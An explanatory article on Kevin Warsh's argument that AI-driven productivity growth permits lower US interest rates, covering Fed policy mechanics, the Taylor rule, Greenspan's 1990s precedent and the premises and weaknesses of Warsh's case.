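# Kevin Warsh's case that AI-driven productivity gains permit lower interest rates

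## How the Fed sets interest rates and where productivity enters

Kevin Warsh was a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, from 2006 to 2011. He then worked at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, and returned to the Fed as chair in May 2026. Before returning, he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would raise productivity and restrain inflation, leaving room for lower interest rates. In September 2026, the Fed raised rates for the first time since 2023 (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*).

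Warsh's claim has a stronger and a weaker version. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported in April 2026 that he thought AI warranted rate cuts, while other central bankers thought the gains might come in time without justifying cuts in the short term. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh’s Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026) gives the weaker version, that AI could justify lower rates than the economy would otherwise need. A central bank can raise rates and still be consistent with this version if it would have raised them further without the productivity gains. The September increase is therefore weaker evidence against Warsh's claim than it seems, and the claim has to be judged on how productivity affects interest rates.

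Warsh is a lawyer by training. He worked at the investment bank Morgan Stanley from 1995 to 2002 and then as a White House economic policy aide until 2006, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh, Chairman* (2026). Federal Reserve History's *Kevin Warsh* dates his first term at the Fed from February 24, 2006 to March 31, 2011, a period that included the whole 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards, besides his Hoover fellowship, he lectured at Stanford's business school and was a partner at Duquesne Family Office, an investment firm. Some observers considered him a hawk, someone inclined to keep rates high for fear of inflation. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that this label fits poorly with an argument for lower rates.

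### The dual mandate and the policy rate

Congress has given the Fed two main goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which economists call the dual mandate. The law also mentions moderate long-term interest rates, which the Fed expects to follow from the other two. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed body that votes on interest rates, explains how it interprets these goals in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026). It aims for inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which broadly covers what households consume. It sets no numerical target for employment because maximum employment can't be measured directly and changes for reasons that have little to do with the Fed.

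The committee also holds that inflation over the longer run depends mainly on monetary policy. If that is right, faster productivity growth can only change the interest rate the Fed needs to reach 2 percent inflation, not what inflation will be in ten years.

The FOMC's main tool is its target range for the federal funds rate, or policy rate, at which banks borrow overnight. Few borrowers outside banks pay this rate, but other rates move with it. When the FOMC raises it, loans to households and businesses become more expensive. The San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* also describes effects through the availability of bank loans and household wealth. People and firms then spend less, and firms whose sales slow raise prices less rapidly, as the Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* explains. These effects take time, so the committee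 has to set rates based on a forecast of the economy, which is why beliefs about future productivity can affect its current decision.

Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation. If the Fed's policy rate is 4 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the real rate is 1 percent. If inflation then falls to 2 percent and the Fed does nothing, the real rate doubles to 2 percent. A central bank that sees inflation falling permanently therefore has a reason to cut its policy rate, even if it only wants to keep the real rate unchanged.

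### Potential output, the output gap and the neutral rate

Potential output is the most the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. A positive gap means demand exceeds what workers and machines can comfortably supply, and a negative gap means some of them are idle.

Productivity matters because potential output is roughly the number of hours people can work multiplied by what they produce in an hour. Suppose an economy produces 101 units and its central bank estimates potential output at 100. The output gap is plus 1 percent, and the economy looks overheated. If new software has in fact raised potential to 102, the gap is about minus 1 percent and the economy has spare capacity, even though actual output is still 101.

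Statisticians can measure what an economy produced, but they can only estimate its potential output, which is what it could have produced. Warsh (2026) made the same point in *In Our Time*, a speech to the central bankers' annual gathering at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, saying that "we never see, and can only infer" the supply side of the economy. A chair who thinks the economy can produce more than the standard estimates imply is therefore hard to refute, but also has very little evidence to show doubtful colleagues until inflation falls.

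Unemployment, the usual cross-check, may also be misleading. In a February 2026 speech, Fed governor Lisa Cook argued that AI could raise unemployment through labor market churn while growth stayed strong (Federal Reserve, 2026). The added unemployment might not reflect slack, the spare capacity that lower rates can put to work. Rate cuts might then not help the unemployed without also raising inflation.

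The neutral rate, written r*, is the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Like potential output, it is an estimate. A policy rate restrains demand when, after subtracting inflation, it is above r*. In *Economic outlook and supply-side (dis)inflation dynamics*, a speech he gave as the Fed's vice chair, Jefferson (2026) said that r* reflects the balance between saving and investment. He expected lasting productivity gains to raise r* at least temporarily, which would weaken the case for lower rates.

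### Unit labor cost

Productivity also enters through costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles the productivity figures, defines unit labor cost as the cost of the labor used to produce one unit of output. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour.

Take a worker who earns $40 an hour and makes 20 units in that hour, at a labor cost of $2.00 a unit. Her pay goes up 4 percent, to $41.60. If her productivity goes up 1.5 percent, to 20.3 units, each unit now costs about $2.05 in labor, an increase of roughly 2.5 percent. If her productivity goes up 2.5 percent instead, to 20.5 units, the cost is about $2.03, an increase of roughly 1.5 percent. For small changes, subtraction is close enough:

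unit labor cost growth ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

The slower case resembles actual data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in the last quarter of 2024, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, productivity at 1.5 percent and unit labor costs at 2.2 percent. With the same pay increases and one more percentage point of productivity growth, unit labor costs would have risen at a rate well below the Fed's 2 percent inflation target, which a central banker would find attractive.

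But slower cost growth does not necessarily mean slower price growth. Gerald Cohen, chief economist at the Kenan Institute of Private Enterprise, told Marketplace (2024), a public radio program, that firms whose costs grow more slowly "don't need to have big increases in prices" to keep their profit margins. Firms may still make those increases, or their workers may ask for the difference in higher pay. The table shows where the extra point of productivity growth goes in each case, assuming for simplicity that labor is the only cost. All figures are percent a year.

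| Case | Pay | Productivity | Unit labor cost | Prices | Pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain goes into lower inflation | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain goes into profits | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain goes into wages | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Workers benefit equally from lower inflation and bigger raises, but only lower inflation gives the Fed a reason to cut interest rates.

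Which of these happens depends on how hard firms compete for customers and staff, which in turn depends on demand. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech he gave as president of the St. Louis Fed, Musalem (2026) described two opposing effects. Higher productivity directly cuts production costs, but it also leads people to expect higher incomes, so they spend and invest more now, and firms bid up wages to meet the orders. Jefferson drew the policy implication that the Fed, because it influences demand, has some influence over whether a productivity gain lowers or raises inflation. A Fed chair therefore cannot simply take lower inflation as given and cut rates on that basis, because a cut adds to demand, which can offset the gain's downward pressure on inflation.

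The figures for 2025 show how loose the link can be. Unit labor cost rose only 1.3 percent over the year to the fourth quarter, according to early Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates reported in investingLive's *Unit labor costs for Q4*. PCE prices rose an estimated 2.9 percent over the year to December, and Jefferson blamed the stall in disinflation mainly on tariffs. The comparison is rough, because households also buy imports and housing, whose prices depend little on American workers' pay. Still, the same labor cost release showed labor's share of output down to 53.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Warsh himself said in August 2026 that profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 had grown by more than 20 percent in a year and that margins were high by historical standards. Such profit growth and margins would be expected if firms were keeping a good part of the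 gain, though strong demand could also produce them.

Unit labor cost can change so much between quarters that a single quarter's figure is very weak evidence of a trend. In the third quarter of 2025, by the first estimate of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9 percent and productivity at 4.9 percent, so unit labor cost fell at a rate of 1.9 percent. The next quarter, pay rose at a rate of 5.7 percent and unit labor cost at 2.8 percent.

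Warsh said at Jackson Hole that wage growth had not been a reliable indicator of future inflation "for a very long time". If he is right, unit labor cost, which is calculated from pay and productivity, may describe the tendency of inflation over many years but be a poor way to forecast the next year's inflation.

### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula that came fairly close to reproducing the Fed's actual decisions from 1987 to 1992. With an inflation target of 2 percent, it reads:

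policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The policy rate is the federal funds rate, in percent. Here the neutral rate, r*, is the longer-run value of that rate after subtracting inflation. Taylor fixed r* at 2 percent. Inflation is the percentage rise in prices over the past four quarters, and the term in brackets is inflation minus the target. The output gap is the percentage difference between real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) and potential output.

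Inflation appears twice in the formula, so a one-point rise in inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. The rate has to rise by more than inflation does. If it rose by less, the real rate would fall and borrowing would get cheaper when the Fed wanted to discourage it.

Productivity can affect every term on the right-hand side. It can lower inflation if firms pass their savings on to customers, and it can lower the output gap if demand does not grow to match the new capacity. Either would call for a lower policy rate. Productivity can also raise r*, which would call for a higher one. A one-point change in r* moves the policy rate by a full point, while a one-point change in the output gap moves it by half a point.

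Economists differ on whether the weight on the output gap should be one-half. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* includes the balanced-approach rule, which doubles that weight, so an upward revision of potential output has twice the effect on the prescribed rate. Another variant uses only inflation and GDP growth, leaving out r* and potential output because its advocates distrust the estimates. Under that rule, rates would rise by the same amount whether growth came from better technology or a surge in spending, which would be the wrong response to a real productivity boom if Warsh's account is correct.

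Fed officials consult such rules but do not treat them as binding. Taylor wrote in the original article that following a rule mechanically "is not practical", and Warsh said in August 2026 that economists do not yet know enough to rely rigorously on one. The formula is most useful for making an argument specific. Anyone who says that AI should lower interest rates ought to be able to say which term it lowers and by how much.

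### A higher price level and continuing inflation

If a price index jumps from 100 to 103 and stays there, measured inflation is 3 percent for twelve months and then zero, though prices stay higher. If the index instead keeps rising 3 percent a year, it reaches 103, then 106.1, then 109.3. Over the first year, nobody can tell the two cases apart from the index alone. But the Fed needs to respond to the steady climb, and not to the jump once it is over.

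Warsh relies heavily on this distinction. After his confirmation hearing in April 2026, Senator Raphael Warnock asked him in writing whether tariffs had contributed to inflation. Warsh (2026) answered that many things can change the price level, but that inflation "is up to the Fed." In July he applied the same reasoning to AI. According to Axios' *Warsh* (2026), he expected the investment boom to raise measured prices over the following year, but did not regard a one-time change in prices as necessarily inflationary, because he expected supply to respond. Jefferson had already treated tariffs as a probable one-time shift in prices, provided that people keep expecting low inflation and so do not build the increase into their next round of wages and prices.

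The disagreement is over this condition. A run of separate one-time price increases looks much like inflation to the people paying them, and may become inflation if they start to plan on more. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, from October 2026, Warsh (2026) described the Fed's job as making sure that price changes in some sectors "do not broaden out across the economy". One way to check is to count how many prices are rising quickly, as he had done at Jackson Hole. Using the 199 components of the PCE index, he found that 54 percent of the goods and services in it had gone up by more than 3 percent in a year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic, which suggests that the increases were not confined to a few sectors.

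The same distinction applies to productivity, where it is less favorable to the case for lower rates. Suppose AI raises output per hour by an extra 5 percent over five years and then adds nothing further. Unit labor cost grows about one point a year more slowly during those five years, then returns to its old pace. If firms pass the savings on, prices stay permanently lower than they would have been, but the downward pressure on inflation ends when the extra gains end.

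## The 1990s precedent: Alan Greenspan and the computer boom

Warsh's model is Alan Greenspan, Fed chair from 1987 to 2006, who acted on productivity gains before the statistics showed them. Trump administration officials cited the same precedent, as Axios noted when Greenspan died in June 2026. In 1996 Greenspan argued that computers had raised potential output by more than the official figures implied, and the FOMC left its policy rate unchanged although many economists expected an increase. Later data largely supported him on productivity. But he had argued for holding rates steady rather than cutting them, and by 2000 he was raising them, partly because productivity was growing so fast.

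### Why the Fed expected inflation in 1996

The FOMC raised its policy rate by three percentage points, to 6 percent, in the year to early 1995, then cut it to 5.25 percent by early 1996. Unemployment fell to 5.1 percent in August 1996. Most economists thought inflation would keep rising if unemployment stayed below a certain level, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), because firms would have to outbid each other for workers. Fed staff estimated that level at 5.5 to 6 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). The economist Martin Feldstein estimated it at 6.23 percent and thought his chance of being wrong was "quite low", according to CEPR (2016), a Washington research group.

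The productivity figures made the outlook seem worse. As first published, they showed productivity growing 3.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 but 0.4 percent in the following year. Pay was rising by about 3 percent a year, so unit labor costs should have been rising nearly as fast.

Laurence Meyer, an economic forecaster, joined the Fed's board that June. In *Inside the FOMC*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls the staff warning at his first meeting that the economy had grown at a rate of about 3 percent in the first half of the year, while potential output was growing at 2 percent. The staff forecast carried so much weight that he came to think of it as a thirteenth member of the twelve-member committee. He was surprised that Greenspan disagreed with it on both inflation and productivity.

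### How Greenspan inferred productivity from profits

Greenspan inferred productivity growth from figures he trusted more. Suppose pay rises 4 percent, prices rise 2 percent, and other costs don't fall. If productivity grows only 1 percent, unit labor cost rises 3 percent, faster than prices, so profit margins must shrink. If margins hold steady instead, unit labor cost can't have risen more than 2 percent, so productivity must have grown at least 2 percent.

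In July 1996, Greenspan told Congress that profit margins had held up unusually late into the expansion and that wages were rising more slowly than expected from past experience (*Testimony, Greenspan*, 1996). Anderson and Kliesen (2010) traced his argument through two decades of meeting transcripts in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*. In May 1997, for example, he inferred from pay data that productivity had grown by about 3 percent over the previous year, while the staff estimated its trend at 1.2 percent.

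He also listened to companies, which were buying computers and reporting large savings. In December 1995 he told the FOMC that the gains were hard to find in the official figures mainly because "the data are lousy". He drew on work by the Stanford economist Paul David on electric power, which took decades to raise productivity because businesses first had to reorganize around it. Greenspan presented this as a hypothesis and thought confirming it might take five to ten years.

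In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break the productivity figures down by sector. The breakdown implied that productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people found believable. The most likely cause was faulty price indexes. If statisticians overstate how much the price of a haircut or a legal consultation has risen, they understate how much service the seller has produced.

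But the study was weaker support than it seemed. It found errors in the data but, as Anderson and Kliesen note, no support for an acceleration in productivity growth. An error that lowers measured growth every year for twenty years can't explain why inflation began to behave differently in 1996. Greenspan conceded much of this in November, when he said that inflation would rise if wages accelerated relative to productivity, however badly the Fed was underestimating productivity. Profit margins were better evidence, but not conclusive, because a firm can also keep its margins without any gain in productivity if its imported parts get cheaper.

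Greenspan had another explanation, which admirers of his foresight tend to leave out. He thought workers feared losing their jobs to new technology and were accepting smaller raises in return for security. In November 1996 he told the committee that this, or something like it, explained a very significant part of the puzzle and was "clearly a transitory phenomenon". He thought the effect was ending but didn't want to "bet the ranch" on it. By February 1999 he had dropped the explanation, because workers had become less fearful and pay still wasn't accelerating.

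### What his colleagues replied

On September 24, 1996, the FOMC voted 11 to 1 to hold the policy rate. Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, dissented in favor of a modest increase because tight labor markets had eventually led to inflation in the past. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), members accepted that true productivity growth was probably higher than measured, but they gave other reasons for waiting: the expansion seemed to be slowing, inflation excluding food and energy was flat or falling, and any pickup would probably be small and gradual. A member could accept these reasons and vote to hold without believing in a computer revolution. The committee also kept a formal bias toward raising rates before its next meeting.

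Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor and later its chair, was among those worried. Meyer wrote years later, in a passage that CEPR quotes, that he and Yellen had told Greenspan they "loved him" but could not support him much longer if he kept postponing a rate increase. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (1996), from November, records both of them warning that the Fed might be "living on borrowed time". Yellen agreed that the NAIRU had fallen below 6 percent but found it hard to defend a figure as low as 5.2 percent, the unemployment rate at the time. Meyer thought firms might absorb higher labor costs for a while by accepting thinner margins, but would eventually refuse to.

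William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, thought that profitability was already falling. His researchers had found no convincing reason to think that productivity gains were absorbing higher labor costs. This objection was central to Greenspan's case, since thinner margins would have meant that productivity gains were not offsetting wage increases. Greenspan replied that margins still seemed to be holding up. The presidents of the Richmond and St. Louis Feds wanted a quarter-point rate increase anyway, and two others said they could have accepted one.

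Meyer remained a prominent skeptic through 1997, but by May 1999 he accepted that productivity growth had picked up. After Greenspan's death, Yellen (2026, in *Remembering Greenspan*) singled out his command of data and his willingness to dig through it himself.

### The figures from 1995 to 2000

Revised data show productivity growth rising from 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 2.5 percent a year later, instead of collapsing as it had in the data the FOMC saw. The estimate of average annual growth from 1989 to 1995 also rose, from 0.89 percent in September 1996 to 1.51 percent by June 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026). One reason is that statisticians began counting business software as investment in 1999, which raised measured output.

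The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* puts growth at 2.5 to 3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004. All figures in the table are percentages. The productivity figures for 1995 and 1996 cover the year to the third quarter, and those for 1997 and 1998 cover nonfinancial corporations. The 1999 figure is Greenspan's income-based estimate for the year to June, and the 2000 figure is the pace the staff saw that August. Inflation is measured by the consumer price index, except in 2000.

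| Year | Productivity growth, seen at the time | Seen later | Unemployment | Inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3.4 | 1.6 | about 5.5 | about 3 | 6, then cuts |
| 1996 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.1 in August | about 3 | 5.25 |
| 1997 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.7 by year-end | 5.5 from March |
| 1998 | 3.8 | 2.5–3 (1996–2004 average) | 4.5 | below 2 | 5.5, cut to 4.75 |
| 1999 | about 3.5 | 2.5–3 (same average) | 4.2 | below 2 at first | 4.75, then increases |
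| 2000 | 5–6 | 2.5–3 (same average) | 4.0 | about 2, without food and energy | 6.5 from May |

Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, drifted lower throughout 1996 and 1997, so Greenspan was also right about inflation. The staff missed the start of the productivity boom and were most optimistic just before it faded. They estimated trend productivity growth at 0.9 percent in February 1997, 1.5 percent in May 1998 and 3.5 percent in August 2000. By December 2001 they had cut their projection for the following year to 1.5 percent.

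### Holding, cutting and raising

The FOMC raised the policy rate by a quarter point in March 1997, citing strong demand, and then held it at 5.5 percent well into 1998. Because inflation was falling, the real rate rose to around 3 percent in 1997, about as high as at the peak of the 1994–95 increases. A central bank that wanted to pass the benefits of productivity on to borrowers would have cut rates. Greenspan's Fed didn't cut them until late 1998, after Russia had defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, had collapsed.

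Starting in mid-1999, the Fed raised its benchmark interest rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in less than a year. Greenspan still believed in the productivity gains, but he had come to think they were raising demand as well as supply, because investors who expected ever-higher profits bid up share prices and households spent some of their new wealth. In February 2000 he proposed an increase without any evidence that inflation was rising. In May he told colleagues that companies' unit costs had fallen over the previous six months, but still recommended an increase of half a point.

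Anderson and Kliesen (2011) conclude in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* that policymakers first welcomed the productivity boom and later saw it as a threat. Whether the later interest rate increases were wise is a separate question. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, suggested in June 2000 that the Fed might already have raised rates enough, and a recession began in March 2001.

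Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said in early 2026 that the question for Greenspan "wasn't, 'Should we cut rates because productivity growth is higher?'" (Wiseman (2026), in *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*). The economist Jason Furman credits Greenspan with seeing the acceleration earlier than most, but argues that the rest of the legend doesn't match the record (Furman (2026), in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*). The episode still supports the weaker version of Warsh's claim, since rates in 1996 were probably lower than they would have been under a chair who believed the staff forecast.

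### Other reasons inflation stayed low

Factors other than productivity also helped hold down inflation. The dollar was rising in the autumn of 1996, which made imports cheaper. In early 1998, Fed staff expected cheap imports to restrain prices, and a year later Greenspan said that excess capacity around the world was holding down the prices of traded goods. These factors were probably important because they limited what American firms could charge, even when their own costs rose.

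Energy prices poorly explain 1996, when food and energy pushed inflation up. They may account for some of the drop in overall inflation during 1997, and Gramlich later said that temporary factors had held down even core inflation in 1998 and 1999. Budget surpluses came too late to explain the 1996 decision. That November, Fed governor Alice Rivlin still hoped that Congress and the White House would keep reducing the deficit.

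Some of the fall in inflation came from changes in how it was measured. The staff estimated in November 1996 that new methods had already lowered measured consumer price inflation by 0.2 percentage points and would lower it by another 0.3 by 1998. Together, these reductions are a sizable part of the decline from about 3 percent to below 2. Tight monetary policy probably also lowered inflation, given the rate increases of 1994–95 and the high real rate that followed.

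The Fed's economists never settled how much of the low inflation of the late 1990s was due to productivity growth. In August 2001, after new data had lowered estimates of productivity growth, they attributed less of it to productivity. In a June 2002 presentation, Fed staff suggested that faster productivity growth, together with wages that were slow to catch up, explained most of the unexpected fall in inflation. If wages were only slow to catch up, the effect on inflation would have faded even if productivity had kept growing at the faster rate.

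### How 2026 differs

Greenspan could wait partly because inflation was falling gradually. By 2026, inflation had been above the Fed's target for more than five years, so households and firms had more reason to expect further increases. The table includes several other differences that Wiseman describes.

| Condition | Mid-to-late 1990s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Low and drifting down | Above target for over five years |
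| Trade | Falling tariffs and barriers | Sweeping new tariffs |
| Immigration | Surging | A government crackdown |
| Federal budget | Shrinking deficits, then surpluses | Large deficits every year |
| Energy | Price rise in 1996 that soon faded | A new energy shock |
| Productivity gains | Missing from early data | Visible in the data |
| Policy rate | 5.25 percent in 1996 | About 3.6 percent in March |

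Differences in the productivity data weaken the analogy most. Productivity grew by about 2.4 percent a year over the three years to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, and the pickup began before most companies had adopted AI (Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026)). Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said the 1990s gains were visible "everywhere except in the statistics", whereas in 2026 economists could see a surge but struggled to link it to AI. Greenspan's case depended on the Fed underestimating what the economy could already produce. Now that official figures show strong growth, forecasters have probably built much of it into their estimates. A chair who wants lower rates than those estimates imply must therefore argue that larger gains are still to come, and current profits and prices are much weaker evidence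 for that.

The AI boom was also widely known. Goolsbee argued in May 2026 that a surprise productivity surge, as in 1995, leaves more room for low rates. If people expect the surge to continue, as in 1999, he argued that the Fed should be readier to raise rates, because people spend the gains before they arrive (Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026)).

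## Warsh's argument before his nomination, 2025 to January 2026

Warsh was calling for lower interest rates by July 2025, several months before he argued in any detail that AI justified them. At first he argued mainly that the Fed could lower rates if it owned fewer bonds. He made the AI argument most fully in December 2025, eight weeks before President Donald Trump nominated him on January 30, 2026. He never defended two claims the AI argument depends on, that AI would add more to supply than to demand and that it would leave the neutral rate roughly unchanged.

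### What he said in 2025

In *Commanding Heights*, a lecture at the International Monetary Fund on April 25, Warsh (2025) criticized the Fed for waiting on economic data that statisticians later revise, and for publishing forecasts that then constrain officials. He did not mention AI or call for rate cuts. He also said that no plausible economic growth could bring in enough revenue to match the rise in federal spending.

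A month later he was more hopeful. In an interview recorded on May 28 and published by the Hoover Institution (2025), he said the United States was on "the front end of a productivity boom". The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, expected growth of 1.7 or 1.8 percent a year over the next decade. Warsh expected more because of new technology, deregulation and Americans' willingness to take risks. He said one extra percentage point a year would bring the government another $4.5 trillion. He also wanted lower interest rates, but he based his case for them on the Fed's bond holdings rather than productivity.

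He brought AI into the discussion of Fed policy in a CNBC interview on July 17. According to notes by investingLive (2025), he said that AI could reduce costs in the long run, called this a golden opportunity, and said he worried the Fed couldn't see it. The radio station KTIK (2025) reported that he also criticized Fed officials for their "hesitancy to cut rates" and thought their earlier mistake on inflation still affected them. MNI's *Regional Fed Banks Could Face Revamp Under Warsh* noted that month that he did not say when rates should fall or by how much.

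By October 1 he was saying that the economy was accelerating and that weak job figures only reflected conditions six to nine months earlier. He told Nicolaci da Costa, in *Warsh Wants Fed Out Of U.S. Treasury's Business*, that the country would be in the early stages of a long productivity boom if the Fed were not undermining Trump's policies. A central banker who thinks the economy is speeding up would normally want higher rates, so Warsh needed a reason to think faster growth would not raise inflation.

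Warsh (2025) wrote in *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, a Wall Street Journal column from November, that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". He said the Fed should drop its forecast of weak growth and inflation of about 2.8 percent, which is 40 percent above its target. But the column mentions lower interest rates only in a passage about the Fed's bond holdings. It leaves readers to infer the connection with AI, which is that a Fed that expects less inflation has less reason to keep rates high.

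He also wrote that one more percentage point of annual productivity growth would double living standards within a generation. This is roughly right for total growth, since output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 percent a year and in about 28 years at 2.5 percent. The extra point alone would take 70 years to double output per hour.

Warsh gave the fullest version of his argument on December 4, when he spoke to Sadi Khan, chief executive of the financial technology company Aven, according to the real estate news site GlobeSt (2026). He called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes". He also thought it could be "structurally disinflationary", as the internet had been, according to the CNN report *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026). This time he connected AI to the Fed's rate decisions, citing Greenspan's refusal to raise rates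 in the 1990s. On the day of his nomination, Bloomberg Law's *Fed Pick Warsh on Lower Rates, Balance Sheet and ‘Regime Change’* (2026) listed lower rates, a smaller balance sheet and new economic models among the changes he wanted.

### The separate claim about the Fed's balance sheet

The Fed's balance sheet consists mostly of government bonds and mortgage securities, which it bought with money it created. These purchases raise bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. The Fed's assets peaked at $9 trillion after the pandemic and had fallen to $6.6 trillion by October 2025.

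Warsh argued in May 2025 that the Fed's bond holdings and the policy rate are both tools of monetary policy. In his view, the large holdings put too much money into the economy and kept inflation above target. If the Fed shrank them, he reasoned, inflation would fall and the Fed could set a lower policy rate. For example, if selling a certain amount of bonds restrains spending as much as a half-point increase in the policy rate, the Fed could sell those bonds, cut the rate by half a point, and leave the total restraint unchanged.

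On this reasoning, a lower policy rate would mostly change who benefits from monetary policy, without loosening it overall. Warsh wrote in November that money was too easy on Wall Street and credit too tight on Main Street, and he wanted to shift support from owners of financial assets to households and smaller businesses.

The plan might not help homebuyers. In October, Warsh complained that mortgage rates had risen a full percentage point after the Fed cut its policy rate in September 2024. But mortgage rates depend mainly on long-term interest rates, which selling bonds tends to raise.

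The merits of this argument don't depend on AI or productivity growth, so a productivity boom would not be evidence for it. It is also a much older part of Warsh's thinking, since he left the Fed in 2011 after disagreeing with its second round of bond purchases.

### His quarrel with the Fed's models

In the November column, Warsh urged the Fed to abandon the "dogma" that inflation comes from too much growth and too much pay. He was attacking the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation that underlay the forecasts Greenspan doubted in 1996. A forecaster who relies on it will see strong growth and rising wages as warnings of inflation.

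In April, Warsh also criticized the large "black-box" models known as DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, which simulate households and firms that plan ahead and respond to random shocks. He listed faith in these models among the intellectual errors that contributed to the high inflation after the pandemic.

His own view of inflation owes a lot to the economist Milton Friedman, who taught him at Stanford and for whom inflation was always a matter of money. The idea can be written as an equation in growth rates:

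money growth + velocity growth ≈ inflation + output growth

Velocity is the number of times a dollar is spent in a year. If the money supply grows 5 percent, velocity stays constant and output grows 2 percent, inflation is about 3 percent. If AI raises output growth to 3 percent and nothing else changes, inflation falls to about 2 percent. Workers can also get larger raises because they are producing more.

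But money growth probably won't stay the same if the Fed cuts rates. Cheaper credit leads people to borrow more, and banks create money when they lend. Warsh may have expected a smaller balance sheet to keep money growth down, but he did not explain how much it would have to shrink to offset a given rate cut. Hetzel (2026) made a similar complaint in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, a Mercatus Center brief. He found nothing in Warsh's statements about how the Fed would keep money creation consistent with stable prices, and wasn't sure that Warsh distinguished money from credit.

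The "dogma" is also something of a caricature. In standard models, growth raises inflation only when output rises faster than potential output, and pay does so only when it rises faster than productivity. A Fed economist who thought potential output was growing at 3 percent a year instead of 2 could use the same equations and forecast lower inflation. So Warsh could have accepted most of the theory and disputed the estimate of potential growth, and his colleagues would probably have been easier to persuade.

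### The five premises

Five things have to be true for AI to justify lower interest rates in the way Warsh suggested. The table shows how far he argued for each before his nomination.

| Premise | What Warsh offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises what the economy can produce | Investment figures, anecdotes from companies, the example of the internet | Argued |
| Supply grows more than demand | A general denial that growth causes inflation | Mostly assumed |
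| The gain comes soon enough to matter for policy | A prediction about leading companies | Partly argued |
| The neutral rate does not rise enough to cancel the gain | Nothing | Assumed |
| The Fed can recognize the gain in time | Greenspan's example, criticism of official data | Argued |

In the column, Warsh supported his claim that the economy could produce more mainly with investment figures. He cited more than $5.4 trillion of private capital investment in 2025 and equipment spending growing by around 8 percent a year, more than twice as fast as under President Joe Biden. These figures show that companies expected to produce more. But a data center adds to demand during construction and to supply only once it is running, so the same figures are a reason to doubt that supply was growing faster than demand.

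Vincent Reinhart, chief economist at BNY Investments and a former Fed official, accepted that AI would probably raise productivity and lower inflation over time. He thought it was contributing very little to productivity so far, according to *Trump’s Fed pick Kevin Warsh signals aggressive rate cuts*, the Turkish outlet Harici's summary of a Financial Times report. Many economists believed that AI was mainly raising demand, through investment and through wealthy households spending their stock market gains, according to the same summary.

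Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026) quotes Warsh telling Khan that within a year the best companies would do "unimaginable" things and "pick up margins and market share", but that the gains would probably take a while to spread. Wider margins would not lower inflation, though companies may cut prices to win market share. If the gains take as long to spread as Warsh expected, inflation might not fall much in the first year or two, the period that matters most for a decision on rates.

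Martin Baily, who chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, was more skeptical that change would come quickly. He told Wiseman that "companies don't change that fast", because managers have to learn the technology and train their staff. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, later described Warsh's view as fundamentally a long-run bet, consistent with how Warsh had put it in July.

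Warsh's most developed argument for acting early was that an economy could be growing faster without this showing up in the productivity statistics, so policymakers would have to "make a bet". He said the anecdotes had already started to change. Hetzel quotes him as warning that officials who look backward at the data to learn whether potential growth is 3 percent instead of 2 are "going to be late easing". Warsh wanted them to find new sources of information instead of relying on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Commerce Department.

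This is a good reason to think that waiting can do harm, but the Fed would still need a way to distinguish a real boom from hopeful stories. Greenspan had checked his intuition against data on wages, profits and prices, but Warsh had published nothing comparable. In October, Warsh faulted the Fed for repeatedly forecasting lower prices and delivering higher ones. If it cut rates in expectation of AI gains that came late, it would repeat that mistake.

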